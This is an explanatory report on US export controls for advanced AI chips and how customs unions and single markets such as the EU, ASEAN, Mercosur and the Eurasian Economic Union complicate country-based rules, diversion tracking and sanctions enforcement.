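# Nation-states and economic unions as the unit of control for advanced AI chips

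## How chip export controls work and what an economic union changes

Export controls are laws that require government permission, usually a licence, to send certain goods, software or technology abroad. Governments have long applied them to weapons and to dual-use items, which are civilian goods that also have military uses. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them to the processors that train and run large AI systems, mainly to keep those processors from companies in China. Most of the rules name countries, but some countries belong to economic unions, groups of states that have removed barriers to trade among themselves. Inside the European Union (EU), the most integrated of these unions, servers can move from one member state to another without customs checks.

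### One consignment and several governments

Suppose a cloud company in Frankfurt buys a hundred AI servers from a German distributor. Each server holds eight Nvidia H100 processors, which the foundry TSMC made in Taiwan. A few months later the company finds cheaper power near Warsaw and moves the servers there by lorry. It then rents all of them over the network to a software firm in Singapore.

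Taiwan's authorities control the export of the servers from Taiwan. The EU's dual-use regulation, which national offices administer, covers exports from the EU as a whole. Moving the servers from Frankfurt to Warsaw is not an export under that regulation, and goods of this kind need no licence for it.

US law applies at every stage, and its definitions depend on national borders. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, an export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States. A re-export is a shipment of an item covered by US rules from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of end use or end user within a single foreign country. If the servers never entered the United States, no export took place. Their flight from Taiwan to Germany was a re-export, and the distributor's sale in Germany was an in-country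 transfer. The lorry trip to Warsaw was another re-export, because US law treats Germany and Poland as two foreign countries, even though the border between them means little in EU law. If the servers had been bound for Warsaw all along and only passed through Frankfurt, the shipment from Taiwan would have counted as a re-export to Poland.

Rules about shipments are a poor fit for remote access (using chips in a data centre without possessing them), because no hardware moves when the Singapore firm logs in. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, instead controls the end use of the chips. A data centre needs a licence to begin supplying a large volume of computing to a company if the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. This requirement doesn't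 cover a Singapore firm with Singaporean owners, but shipping the same servers to that firm in Singapore would require a licence under another part of the rule.

Complying with one government's export controls does not exempt anyone from complying with the others'. The US regulations state explicitly that a foreign licence and an American one cannot replace each other.

### Why US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

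The main legal basis is the foreign direct product rule, which extends US control to items made abroad with certain American technology. The version for advanced computing has a product test and a destination test.

To meet the product test, an item must be of a listed kind, which includes AI chips above a performance threshold and computers that contain them. It must also either be the direct product of listed US technology or software, or come from a plant that is itself such a product or has a major component that is. TSMC's factories use etching, deposition and inspection machines from American toolmakers, and most designers of advanced chips use American design software, so an advanced AI chip from a leading foundry will nearly always meet the test.

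The destination test is even easier to meet because it covers every location in the world. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has narrower direct product rules for other goods. The one for chipmaking equipment, for example, covers only Macau and the arms-embargoed countries. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the November rule kept the worldwide scope for chips.

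If a European manufacturer builds servers around controlled American parts, the servers also generally come under US rules once those parts exceed 25 percent of the servers' value, or 10 percent for the most heavily sanctioned destinations.

Not every movement of a chip needs a licence. The regulations describe items within US jurisdiction as "subject to the EAR" (Export Administration Regulations), which means only that BIS may regulate them. Other provisions determine when a licence is required. BIS has jurisdiction over the H100s in both Frankfurt and Warsaw, and would keep it if the cloud company sold them on to Brazil. But whether a licence is needed still depends largely on the country, and this causes much of the trouble with economic unions.

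### What BIS does

BIS is part of the US Department of Commerce. It keeps the list of controlled items, issues the rules, decides on licence applications together with other agencies, and investigates breaches. Its principal powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets out. It does not always write its own rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a press release, credits the November rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's current term for AI.)

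A company that wants to move a controlled item has to establish the item's classification, the country of ultimate destination, and the end user and end use, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance on reexports* (2015). The end user or end use can trigger a licence requirement even if the destination raises no concern.

BIS now requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to countries in three of its standing country groups, including the arms-embargo group, and to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It added these five by name because it sees a high risk of diversion there, meaning that lawfully exported chips end up with a user or in a place that the rules do not allow. Germany and Poland are not on the list, so the Frankfurt company can buy its servers and move them to Warsaw without a destination-based chip licence, provided its owners and customers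 do not trigger other restrictions.

BIS has less power to enforce its rules abroad than its jurisdiction implies. Its officials may carry out pre-licence checks and post-shipment verifications, but in another country they must act with due care and, as far as possible, within the host's laws. BIS can impose civil penalties on a foreign company or bar it from receiving American exports. For a cloud business with few other sources of comparable chips, losing its supply is probably worse than a civil penalty.

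### How BIS measures a chip

The performance threshold rests on a measure that BIS calls total processing performance, or TPP. The Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, gives the definition in the entry for controlled AI chips:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

The result is added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), which is most of what a neural network does when it runs. Datasheets count the multiplication and the addition separately, hence the factor of 2, so in practice one can multiply the advertised trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in the inputs. The bit length corrects for precision. A chip can usually perform twice as many 8-bit operations per second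 as 16-bit ones, so without the correction it would look twice as powerful when doing less precise arithmetic.

If a chip reaches different TPP values at different bit lengths, the highest one counts. Only the "dense" figures on a datasheet count, not the larger ones that manufacturers advertise for sparse calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros.

NVIDIA's datasheet lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That figure is for sparse calculations, and the dense figure is half of it, according to the University of Tübingen's *H100* page for users of its computing cluster. The H100 therefore performs about 989 trillion dense operations per second, and 989 × 16 is roughly 15,800. For comparison, the table includes Rubin, a current chip that NVIDIA sells in racks of 72.

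| Chip and bit length | Dense operations per second (trillions) | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 989 | about 15,800 |
| H100, 8-bit | 1,979 | about 15,800 |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 4,000 | 64,000 |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 17,500 | 140,000 |
| Rubin, 4-bit | 35,000 | 140,000 |

The control threshold is a score of 4,800. A chip reaches it with 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, or 600 trillion at 8 bits. The H100 scores 3.3 times the threshold and Rubin about 29 times. A chip's score is based on the bit length that gives the highest value, which more than doubles Rubin's score because its gains are concentrated in short-number arithmetic.

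The controls also cover smaller chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic silicon in square millimetres, so a chip with a TPP of exactly 1,600 is covered if that area is no more than about 270 square millimetres. Without a test like this, a buyer could assemble the same computing power from many small, efficient chips, each below the main threshold.

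BIS has since put TPP to other uses. In January 2026 it moved some chip exports to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review if they meet several conditions, including that the chip's TPP is below 21,000. The H100 is under that limit, and Rubin has nearly seven times the limit. The remote-access rule applies when the total TPP of a data centre, or of several linked ones, exceeds 12 million. The Warsaw installation's 800 H100s total about 12.7 million, so renting all of it to the Singapore firm would need a licence if the firm had a Chinese parent. Just 86 Rubin chips, little more than one rack, would exceed the same threshold.

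### Free-trade areas, customs unions and single markets

Economic unions differ in how closely their members are integrated, and the practical question for chip controls is what happens to a server after it enters the union.

Members of a free-trade area drop tariffs on one another's goods but set their own tariffs on goods from outside. They still need customs posts between them, at least to stop importers from bringing everything in through the member with the lowest tariff. A customs union removes that reason by adopting a single external tariff. Once importers have paid duty at any entry point, their goods can in principle circulate without further duty. A single market adds free movement of services, capital and people, and common rules to make it work. A company in one member can then own a data centre in a second and sell computing to customers in a third, with no more formality than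 at home.

| Bloc | Type | Customs checks between members | Who issues export licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) | Free-trade area | Yes | Each member, for example Singapore Customs |
| Mercosur (Brazil, Argentina and neighbours) | Customs union with many exceptions | Yes | Each member |
| Gulf Cooperation Council | Customs union, with a common market partly in place | Yes | Each member |
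| Eurasian Economic Union (Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Armenia, Kyrgyzstan) | Customs union, with a partial single market | Largely abolished | Each member; in Russia, the Federal Service for Technical and Export Control |
| EU | Customs union and single market | Abolished | Each member, under one EU regulation; in Germany, the Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control |

The last column barely varies. Even blocs with a common external tariff have left export licensing to national governments, presumably because licensing affects defence and foreign policy. The EU has gone furthest towards a shared system, with a common control list and common procedures, but an exporter in Frankfurt still applies to a German office and one in Warsaw to a Polish office.

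### What a rule can attach to

The unit of control is the basis on which a rule determines who may have chips. The obvious unit is the country, as with the five names that BIS added in November. A rule could also use a bloc, for example by treating the whole EU as one destination with one set of conditions at its outer border.

Export controls can also target individual firms. The US Bureau of Industry and Security penalises firms through its Entity List, a register of companies that need a licence for items others can buy freely. In October 2023, it added two Chinese developers of advanced chips and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, according to the trade lawyers Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Rules for individual firms can also ease trade. For example, a government can approve a trusted data centre operator in advance and let it import chips without a licence for each shipment.

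Ownership is a separate unit of control, because a subsidiary in Warsaw can be owned by a parent in Shenzhen. The same October 2023 package created a worldwide licence requirement for controlled chips going to any company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, is in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. Finally, a rule could apply to the chip itself, regardless of country or owner, and require proof, by inspection or technical means, that each processor is where its owner reported it to be.

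Actual rules mix these units. The licence requirement for Malaysia and the other four countries is based on country, but it has an ownership exemption for chips going to companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent, provided the exporter reports them. Two neighbouring data centres in Johor can therefore be subject to different rules for the same server if only one belongs to such a company.

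### Leaking and dividing

A country-based export rule can fail in an economic union in two ways. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have let Germany buy AI chips more freely than Poland. BIS never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

One way the controls can fail is through leakage between member states. The Frankfurt company imports its servers lawfully, then breaks US law by driving them east without a re-export licence. EU law does not treat the trip as an export, so no customs officer asks for a declaration and the German licensing office has no application to examine. The people in a position to notice are the company's own staff, perhaps its supplier, and BIS if it happens to check. If enough companies do the same, the controls on the whole union become closer in practice to those on its least restricted member.

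The other failure arises when every company obeys the rule. A Polish cloud provider has to wait for a licence or go without, while a German competitor can buy the same servers at once, so investors have a reason to build in Germany instead of Poland. The rule restores a trade barrier between members that they spent decades removing. Germany cannot easily help enforce it, because the EU treaties allow members to restrict trade with one another only on narrow grounds such as public security.

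Better enforcement of export controls between members of a union reduces leakage but increases division. A government that wants to limit both failures has to apply the controls at the union's outer border or stop setting them by country.

The severity of the problem depends on the type of union. The November list includes Brazil but not Argentina, its partner in Mercosur, and four members of ASEAN but not the Philippines. In both blocs, customs officers still work at the borders between members and could in principle ask for a US licence number if their governments told them to. The EU has no customs checks between its members. BIS has also warned that countries which tolerate evasion may face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower standing in the US system. It is clear which country that threat applies to when one state controls both the port where the chips arrive and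 the road on which they leave. Inside the EU, the port may be Dutch, the buyer German and the missing servers last seen in Poland, which makes it hard to tell which of the three countries, if any, tolerated evasion.

A single market also lets firms in a restricted member state use chips they cannot buy. A Polish firm, for example, can rent servers in Frankfurt as freely as it buys any other German service. Poland still loses the data centre, its jobs and any strategic value the hardware has, all of which stay in Germany.

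## Country lists that divide a union

The AI Diffusion Rule is the clearest case so far of a chip control that put members of a single market into different groups. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued it as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) in January 2025, a week before President Joe Biden left office. The rule required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, including allies, with exemptions that depended mostly on the buyer's country.

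Commentators soon called the three groups of countries Tier 1, Tier 2 and Tier 3. Tier 1 consisted of the United States and 18 partners. Ten were EU members: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The other eight were Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. A company headquartered in Tier 1 could buy unlimited chips for use there without a licence, once it had signed a certificate stating how it would use them. Tier 3 comprised Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, and BIS would normally refuse licence applications for those countries. Tier 2 comprised nearly all other countries.

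Seventeen EU members were outside Tier 1, according to the European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025), a briefing for a February debate. Six were in central Europe: Poland, Czechia, Slovakia, Hungary, Austria and Slovenia. Three were the Baltic states (Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania), and four were in the south-east: Romania, Bulgaria, Greece and Croatia. The other four were Portugal, Luxembourg, Malta and Cyprus.

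### How much a Tier 2 country could buy

BIS capped the chips it would license for each Tier 2 country from 2025 to the end of 2027 at 790 million TPP. That is about 50,000 H100s, at about 15,800 TPP each. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), puts the exact number at 49,901. BIS would presume approval of licence applications until the cap was used up, then refuse any more.

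A government could at most double its country's cap through a deal assuring the United States that it would protect the chips. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a fact sheet from the day of the announcement, described these deals as covering export controls, clean energy and technology security. Without such a deal, every Tier 2 country had the same cap, including Malta, India and Poland, although Poland has more than sixty times as many people as Malta.

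Each buyer could order up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence and without counting towards the national cap. The exemption covered only direct shipments from seller to buyer, not sales through distributors. The White House expected the great majority of orders to fall under the limit, especially those from universities and medical institutions. Ten Polish buyers that each took the maximum in all three years would have acquired slightly more computing power than Poland's national cap allowed.

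They could not easily have put it all in one place, though, and BIS was worried about very large clusters. It wanted Tier 2 countries to be able to develop any AI model except the most advanced ones. It also let data centre companies get around the cap if they passed a security review to become "validated end users".

BIS fixed the cap in TPP, so a country's limit would have been the same amount of computing power in 2027 as in 2025, while clusters in Tier 1 countries kept growing. CSIS calculated that the cap equaled about 13,200 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, then the next generation. It equals about 5,600 Rubin chips, at 140,000 TPP each, or 78 full racks for an entire country over three years. The small-order limit equals fewer than three Rubin racks a year.

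BIS would have had difficulty counting the chips in each EU country. It planned to add up each country's total from the purchase orders that accompany licence applications, and to subtract chips that failed or that their owners resold or relocated. But no customs office records a server being moved from Warsaw to Frankfurt, so BIS would have had to rely on the owner to report it. Unreported moves would have made its totals for Poland and Germany inaccurate.

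### From Frankfurt to Warsaw under the rule

If the German-owned Frankfurt cloud company had bought 250 servers instead of 100, its order would have contained 2,000 H100s with a total TPP of about 31.7 million, just over the small-order limit. The table shows the rules that it and a Polish competitor would have faced. EU law makes none of these distinctions between the two companies.

| Transaction | Under the AI Diffusion Rule |
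|---|---|
| German company buys the servers for Frankfurt | No licence; a signed certificate |
| German company later moves them to Warsaw | Licence for a re-export; counts towards Poland's cap |
| Polish company buys the same servers for its own site in Frankfurt | Licence, with approval presumed |
| Polish company buys them for Warsaw | Licence, with approval presumed until Poland's cap is full, then refusal |
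| Polish company rents servers in Frankfurt to train a frontier model | The German owner needs permission from BIS |

For the first purchase, the company would only have had to certify to its supplier that it would not pass the chips to anyone located or headquartered outside Tier 1 without permission from BIS. The supplier would have had to forward that certificate to BIS only if the buyer's total reached 253 million TPP, about 16,000 H100s, so BIS would probably not have known about an order for 2,000.

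The lorry trip to Warsaw is not an export under EU law, but it would have needed a US re-export licence because the Tier 1 exemption did not cover Poland. BIS also required a purchase order or an equivalent contract with each application, which a company moving its own equipment would not normally have.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would have presumed approval because the company had its headquarters in Germany, but the chips would still have used up about 4 percent of Poland's cap. BIS confirmed in a 2025 Q&A, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, that chips under an ordinary licence count against the cap of the country that hosts them. A German firm's expansion could therefore have left less of the cap for Polish firms. It is unclear what would have happened once the cap was full, because one paragraph of the rule presumed approval for companies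 headquartered in Tier 1, without specifying where the chips had to be, while another required refusal for destinations that had reached their cap.

The small-order exemption would probably have covered the original hundred servers. The company would still have had to notify BIS before shipping them, because the notice requirement began at 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s.

The Polish company's site in Frankfurt is perhaps the hardest case to reconcile with a single market. Two companies could have had data centres on the same street, under the same German laws and inspectors, but only the one with a Polish parent would have needed a licence. BIS would have presumed approval here too, but the company would still have had to apply and wait.

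The split also applied to renting chips. Under the certificate, the German owner needed permission from BIS to rent its chips to a company from outside Tier 1 that wanted to use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a closed AI model. BIS knew of no openly published model that had been trained with that many. A Polish firm could have kept renting chips in Frankfurt for anything below that threshold.

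### Why BIS separated allies from one another

BIS said that to qualify for Tier 1, a country needed government measures to prevent diversion and an "ecosystem" in which firms would use advanced AI to further the security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its allies. The second criterion is closer to a judgement of how useful a country's AI industry would be to Washington than to an assessment of risk, so a country with excellent customs enforcement could still fail it.

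The rule does not assess individual countries, so it does not show which criterion Portugal or Poland failed. CSIS inferred that enforcement was an unofficial criterion. In its view, the United States wanted partners whose re-export controls closely matched its own, and even a dependable ally might lack the capacity, rigour or will to enforce them. CSIS also said Washington had flagged some close partners in Eastern Europe as diversion risks.

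The older US country groups do not explain the division among EU members. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 740*, the chapter of the regulations on licence exemptions, sorts countries partly by membership of international export-control regimes. Bulgaria, Czechia, Greece and Hungary have as many entries there as Germany. Croatia and Estonia each have one fewer, and Cyprus has two fewer.

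There is still a good case for treating EU members differently. National officials apply the EU's export rules, and a small licensing office with little experience of AI hardware may miss what a large one would catch. A data centre with tens of thousands of chips also tends to stay where it is, so national police would investigate a theft from it and national courts would try the case. If BIS has reason to trust one member's authorities more than another's, a single rating for the whole EU forces it either to trust the weaker authorities too much or to restrict members with stronger ones more than they warrant. Members also differ in their exposure, since Latvia has land borders with Russia and Belarus and Ireland has neither.

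This case is strong for large data centres and much weaker for individual servers. A smuggler can buy chips in Germany and take them out of the EU through Latvia, and a cap on sales to Latvia does not block that route. Latvia's tier also doesn't affect whether its customs officers stop the shipment. The tiers did not follow exposure to smuggling very closely either. Finland, which has the EU's longest border with Russia, was in Tier 1, while Portugal, which is far from Russia, was not.

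### The reaction in Europe

The European Commission objected on the day of the announcement. In *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*, its members for technology and trade complained of restrictions on "selected EU Member States and their companies". They argued that selling to the EU without limits would serve US economic and security interests, and that the EU was an economic opportunity, not a security risk. However, the Commission was badly placed to settle doubts about enforcement because it does not issue export licences or command customs officers.

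eeNews Europe's *Europe joins protests against Biden’s AI chip sales restrictions* reported the European statement alongside complaints from the US Semiconductor Industry Association and from Nvidia, which stood to lose sales and called the rule "sweeping overreach".

Members of the European Parliament said in a formal question to the Commission that the tiers posed a significant challenge to the single market and endangered the EU's common approach to AI. That approach included letting researchers and companies train models on European supercomputers, and Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025) reported fears that the rule could derail those plans.

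CSIS expected Poland and the Baltic states to feel slighted, "bitterly so", after supporting US security policy since Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The Latvian Ministry of Foreign Affairs was milder in public, presenting the coming US limits on Nvidia processors as a way to prevent re-export to third countries. It also reported that Latvia and the other EU members had added AI, quantum and semiconductor technologies to their export control list, with Russia as the main concern. A country in Latvia's position could fairly say that it was already doing much of what the first criterion required.

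CSIS rejected one reply to these complaints, which was that the caps would hardly matter because more than three quarters of the world's AI data centre capacity was already in Tier 1. Telling a country that it is unlikely to lead in AI is different from forbidding it to try, and CSIS thought Tier 2 governments might respond to the caps by building AI systems that depended less on the United States.

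The most specific request came from DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a trade association representing more than 45,000 businesses. It asked BIS that May to treat the EU as a single entity and put every member in Tier 1, citing the shared market and the EU's growing cooperation on defence. The change would have removed the licence requirement for taking chips to Warsaw and the unequal treatment in Frankfurt. It would also have required BIS to accept the enforcement of all 27 members at once, and DIGITALEUROPE did not propose anything that members with weaker enforcement should do in return.

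### A reward for matching US controls

Four months before the Diffusion Rule, BIS used a narrower way of sorting countries, License Exception IEC ("Implemented Export Controls"). In September 2024, it introduced new licence requirements for quantum computers, some chipmaking equipment and a few other advanced technologies, though not AI chips, and waived them for countries that had adopted equivalent controls. Countries qualify item by item, so one can be eligible for quantum computers but not for chipmaking tools. The first EU members to qualify included France, Germany, Italy and Spain, all of which BIS later put in Tier 1.

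Governments know what they must do to get this exemption, which they did not know for Tier 1. But the exemption also divides a union while its members legislate separately. An American manufacturer could send a quantum computer to a qualifying member without a licence, while a customer in another member would have to wait for one. Each government therefore has a reason to copy US controls quickly and alone, before its neighbours do. The difference disappears if all members adopt the same controls together, which requires a common list.

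### How the Diffusion Rule ended

BIS had given companies until May 15, 2025 to start complying with the AI diffusion rule. On May 13, after four months of protests from industry and allied governments, it announced that it would rescind the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, BIS told its enforcement officials to disregard the new requirements and promised a replacement.

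The country groups therefore never came into operation, so the arguments on both sides remain predictions. There is no record of investment moving from Poland to Germany because of the groups, or of servers moving secretly from Germany to Poland.

The rule, including a list with ten EU members on it, remained in the published regulations for a year and a half after the decision, until BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026. Morrison Foerster describes that period as uncertain, since the rule had also written some of BIS's earlier guidance into law and companies could not be sure which parts still applied.

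### The five-country list of November 2026

In the Diffusion Rule, BIS named the countries it trusted and restricted the rest. The rule that removed that list puts Germany and Poland on the same footing again, but it also creates a new list of five countries that BIS considers risky, in addition to those in its standing groups. The five are Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, which belong to ASEAN, and Brazil, which belongs to Mercosur.

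The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the choice by the risk of diversion, which it calls "higher-than-normal" in one passage and "unacceptable" in another. For Malaysia at least, the pace of recent building may explain the concern. CSIS reported in its analysis of the earlier rule that Malaysian data centre capacity was about 100 megawatts in 2023 and on course for about 3,500 by 2027. It expected ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to lease 628 megawatts of that. Leased chips stay where they are, so leasing is not diversion, and BIS covers it through the remote-access control in the same rule. But a country building this fast has many new chips and companies to keep track of.

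The Commerce Secretary may add any country to the list, including an EU member, after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. If the Secretary added Poland alone, the lorry from Frankfurt would again need an American licence.

BIS has also threatened consequences for countries that tolerate evasion. It may take measures against a whole country, such as import restrictions. It may also put the people and companies involved on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them. Penalties on particular people and companies work much the same inside a union as outside it, but import restrictions do not, because the EU conducts trade policy as a bloc. If the United States restricted imports from Poland over missing chips, it would be in a trade dispute with all 27 members, including those that had enforced the controls well.

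Singapore's government responded at once. In *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, Ang (2026) quoted a spokesperson who stressed the country's rule of law and said that it did not condone companies using a connection with Singapore to get round other countries' laws. The spokesperson did not promise to enforce US licence requirements. According to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026), the ministries for digital development and trade said in a joint statement that they were studying the measure, and the government was discussing the details with American officials. BIS is taking comments on the rule until January 19, 2027.

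The new list adds less to the barriers between ASEAN members than the Diffusion Rule would have added between EU members, because ASEAN members never removed their customs posts. Singapore and the Malaysian state of Johor, which face each other across a narrow strait, are ASEAN's two most closely connected data centre markets. The list treats them alike, so a buyer gains nothing by moving an order from one to the other. The Philippines, which is not on the list, may attract some of the orders that would have gone to either.

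Brazil's case is closer to the European one, since Mercosur is a customs union. An ordinary Argentine company can import AI servers without an American chip licence, but it needs one to drive them across the border into Brazil. Customs officers will see the lorry, unlike at the border between Germany and Poland, but they work for Argentina and Brazil, and the missing licence is an offence only under US law.

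## How chips move through a shared customs territory

No customs officer records a lorry carrying servers from Frankfurt to Warsaw, so anyone tracing the servers has to look for records that companies and governments keep for other reasons, mostly tax. The quality of those records affects how hard it is to divert chips through a union and which member state a smuggler would choose.

### The paper trail of one server

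Before a server from the Frankfurt company's order lands, the airline sends EU customs a summary of the cargo. The distributor then files an import declaration with a product code, a value and the importer's name. Computers enter the EU free of duty, so the distributor owes only value added tax (VAT). German customs accepts the declaration and releases the server into "free circulation", which means EU law now treats it like a server built in the EU.

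Customs has no further contact with the server unless it leaves the EU, but the tax offices get some information about the move. VAT law treats a company that moves its own equipment to another member state much as if it had sold the equipment to itself. The Frankfurt company therefore has to report moving the server to Warsaw, and the German and Polish tax offices exchange the totals, which are sums of money with no serial numbers.

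| Step | Record | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival in Frankfurt from Taiwan | Import declaration | German customs |
| Sale to the cloud company | Invoice and VAT return | Both companies; the German tax office sees totals |
| Lorry to Warsaw | Haulier's consignment note and VAT report | The companies; both tax offices see totals |
| Use in Warsaw | Asset register, warranty and support records | The owner and perhaps the supplier |
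| Export from the EU | Export declaration and confirmation of exit | Customs where the exporter declares the goods and where they leave |

The two customs offices in the last row can be in different countries. BIS does not appear in any row and sees these records only if a company or government hands them over.

Even tax records are an incomplete guide to where goods go after they enter the EU. Under a rule called procedure 42, an importer pays no VAT in the country of entry if the goods are going on to a buyer in another member state, who accounts for the tax there. The European Court of Auditors examined this procedure and a scheme for online sales, which together covered €260 billion of imports between 2021 and 2023, according to VATupdate's *EU auditors warn simplified customs procedures insufficient to combat VAT fraud effectively* (2025). The auditors found that national checks were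 inadequate and that tax and customs offices still had trouble sharing data. They also asked the Commission to assess whether evidence of transport should be mandatory, according to VATupdate's *EU simplified import procedures ineffective against VAT fraud* (2025). Governments that struggle to track goods on which they are owed tax will probably do no better with goods that matter mainly to a foreign export-control office.

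### Why the weakest member matters most

Suppose someone buys servers lawfully in one member state and means to send them to a forbidden user outside the union. The buyer can take them out through any member, and each has an expected cost:

expected cost = (chance of detection × penalty) + cost of moving the goods there

A buyer who cares only about money picks the member with the lowest total and goes ahead if the profit exceeds that total. The numbers below are invented and assume a profit of €50,000 per server and a buyer who starts in member A.

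| Member | Chance of detection | Penalty per server | Cost of moving there | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | €400,000 | none | €80,000 |
| B | 10% | €400,000 | €1,000 | €41,000 |
| C | 2% | €250,000 | €2,000 | €7,000 |

If A were on its own, smuggling would lose €30,000 per server on average. Inside the union, the buyer drives to C and expects to make €43,000. Doubling the chance of detecting smuggling in A would change nothing, because no one would smuggle through A when C is available.

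| Change | Cost via A | Cost via B | Cost via C | Does smuggling pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €80,000 | €41,000 | €7,000 | Yes, via B or C |
| A doubles its chance of detection | €160,000 | €41,000 | €7,000 | Yes, via B or C |
| Checks between members add €60,000 to each move | €80,000 | €101,000 | €67,000 | No |
| Every exit has at least a 15% chance of detection and a €400,000 penalty | €80,000 | €61,000 | €62,000 | No |
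| Shared intelligence raises detection to 20% everywhere | €80,000 | €81,000 | €52,000 | No, but only just |

Checks between members work, but they bring back the internal border. A common minimum at the exits has nearly the same effect without restoring that border, and it requires nothing new from A. Sharing intelligence has a more limited effect because C's penalty is still lower. If sharing raised detection in C only to 12 percent, the route through C would cost €32,000 and smuggling would be profitable again.

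C has little reason to fix this alone. It would pay for the extra officers, while most of the benefit would go to those concerned about where the chips end up. C may also earn money from the traffic.

The model assumes that smugglers know roughly where checks are weak. There is some support for this: the auditor who led a September 2026 review of the EU's illegal tobacco market told reporters that criminal networks use AI to work out where to move next, according to The Next Web's *EU auditors say AI is helping tobacco smugglers pick their next target* (2026). The model also leaves out checks by suppliers. A distributor that refuses a suspicious order stops the diversion before the buyer can choose an exit point, although the buyer can then try a distributor in another member state.

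### Choosing a customs office

The sanctions on Russia are the EU's closest test of this model. All 27 members apply the same sanctions, but each runs its own customs service. The European Court of Auditors' *EU trade sanctions against the Russian Federation* (2026) treats the resulting "forum-shopping" as a key risk to the sanctions.

*Too late, too narrow* (The Brussels Times, 2026) explains that EU companies choose customs points in countries with less stringent controls. Customs officers in the Baltic states ask for more documents than others before they let sanctioned goods leave, while those in Italy and Bulgaria ask for fewer. A Swiss news report on the audit describes this pattern in its headline, *Gestoppt in Polen, durchgewunken in Italien* ("Stopped in Poland, waved through in Italy") (Hess, 2026).

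This matches the direction of the effect that the model predicts, but not necessarily its size, because the auditors could not establish from the available data what full and consistent enforcement would have achieved. Italy was also not among the five member states they visited. The auditors had raised the same concern in a 2021 report on import controls, saying that member states needed to apply controls uniformly to keep fraudulent importers from targeting the weaker entry points (summarised in VATupdate's *Customs controls in the EU*, 2021).

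Under the sanctions, EU trade in goods with Russia fell from €253 billion in 2021 to €58 billion in 2025, according to The Brussels Times. The auditors judged the sanctions largely effective at stopping direct exports of the goods Russia's military needs most. Trade could fall this much despite uneven customs checks because most companies obey the law wherever they are. The model applies to the minority that looks for a way around it.

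### Goods that never reached Kyrgyzstan

The Eurasian Economic Union is a harder case because Russia, the sanctioned country, is a member. Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan share a customs territory with Russia, and after February 2022 they could still import most of what Europe would no longer sell to Russia. Goods that reached any of the three could continue to Russia with few checks.

In *The Eurasian roundabout* (2023), Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov tested whether this happened, using monthly export figures for thousands of product groups from 2017 to 2022. They extended the data to the end of 2023 in *Lost in transit* (2024). They classed 2,182 product groups, from semiconductor media to ski suits, as at least partly under EU sanctions.

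Exports to Armenia might have risen simply because its economy was growing, so the economists made three comparisons at once: exports before and after the sanctions, exports to the three countries and to the rest of the world, and exports of sanctioned and unsanctioned goods. Together, these comparisons isolate the extra growth in exports of sanctioned goods to the three countries after the sanctions began. Exports of sanctioned and unsanctioned goods had followed similar paths before March 2022, which makes other explanations less likely.

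In the first version of the study, EU and UK exports of sanctioned goods to the three countries rose 30 percent relative to other goods. In the longer data, the increase was about 25 to 45 percent, depending on the type of goods. The three countries' exports of sanctioned goods to Russia more than tripled relative to other goods. The new routes took only two to four months to appear.

Many of the goods never reached Central Asia or the Caucasus. RFE/RL's *How Central Asia Helps Russia Circumvent Sanctions* describes how a Kazakh or Kyrgyz company orders the goods, an exporter sends them overland with Belarus or Russia as the stated transit country, and a Russian customer takes possession of them on the way.

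Chupilkin and colleagues found this by comparing the exports European countries recorded with the imports the three countries recorded. The two figures had been close for years, but in 2022 the ratio of imports to exports fell by more than 40 percentage points. In each of 2022 and 2023, more than $2 billion of goods recorded as exports were missing from the import records. Armenia and Kyrgyzstan recorded the arrival of 95 percent of one class of European engine parts in 2021 and 17 percent in 2022.

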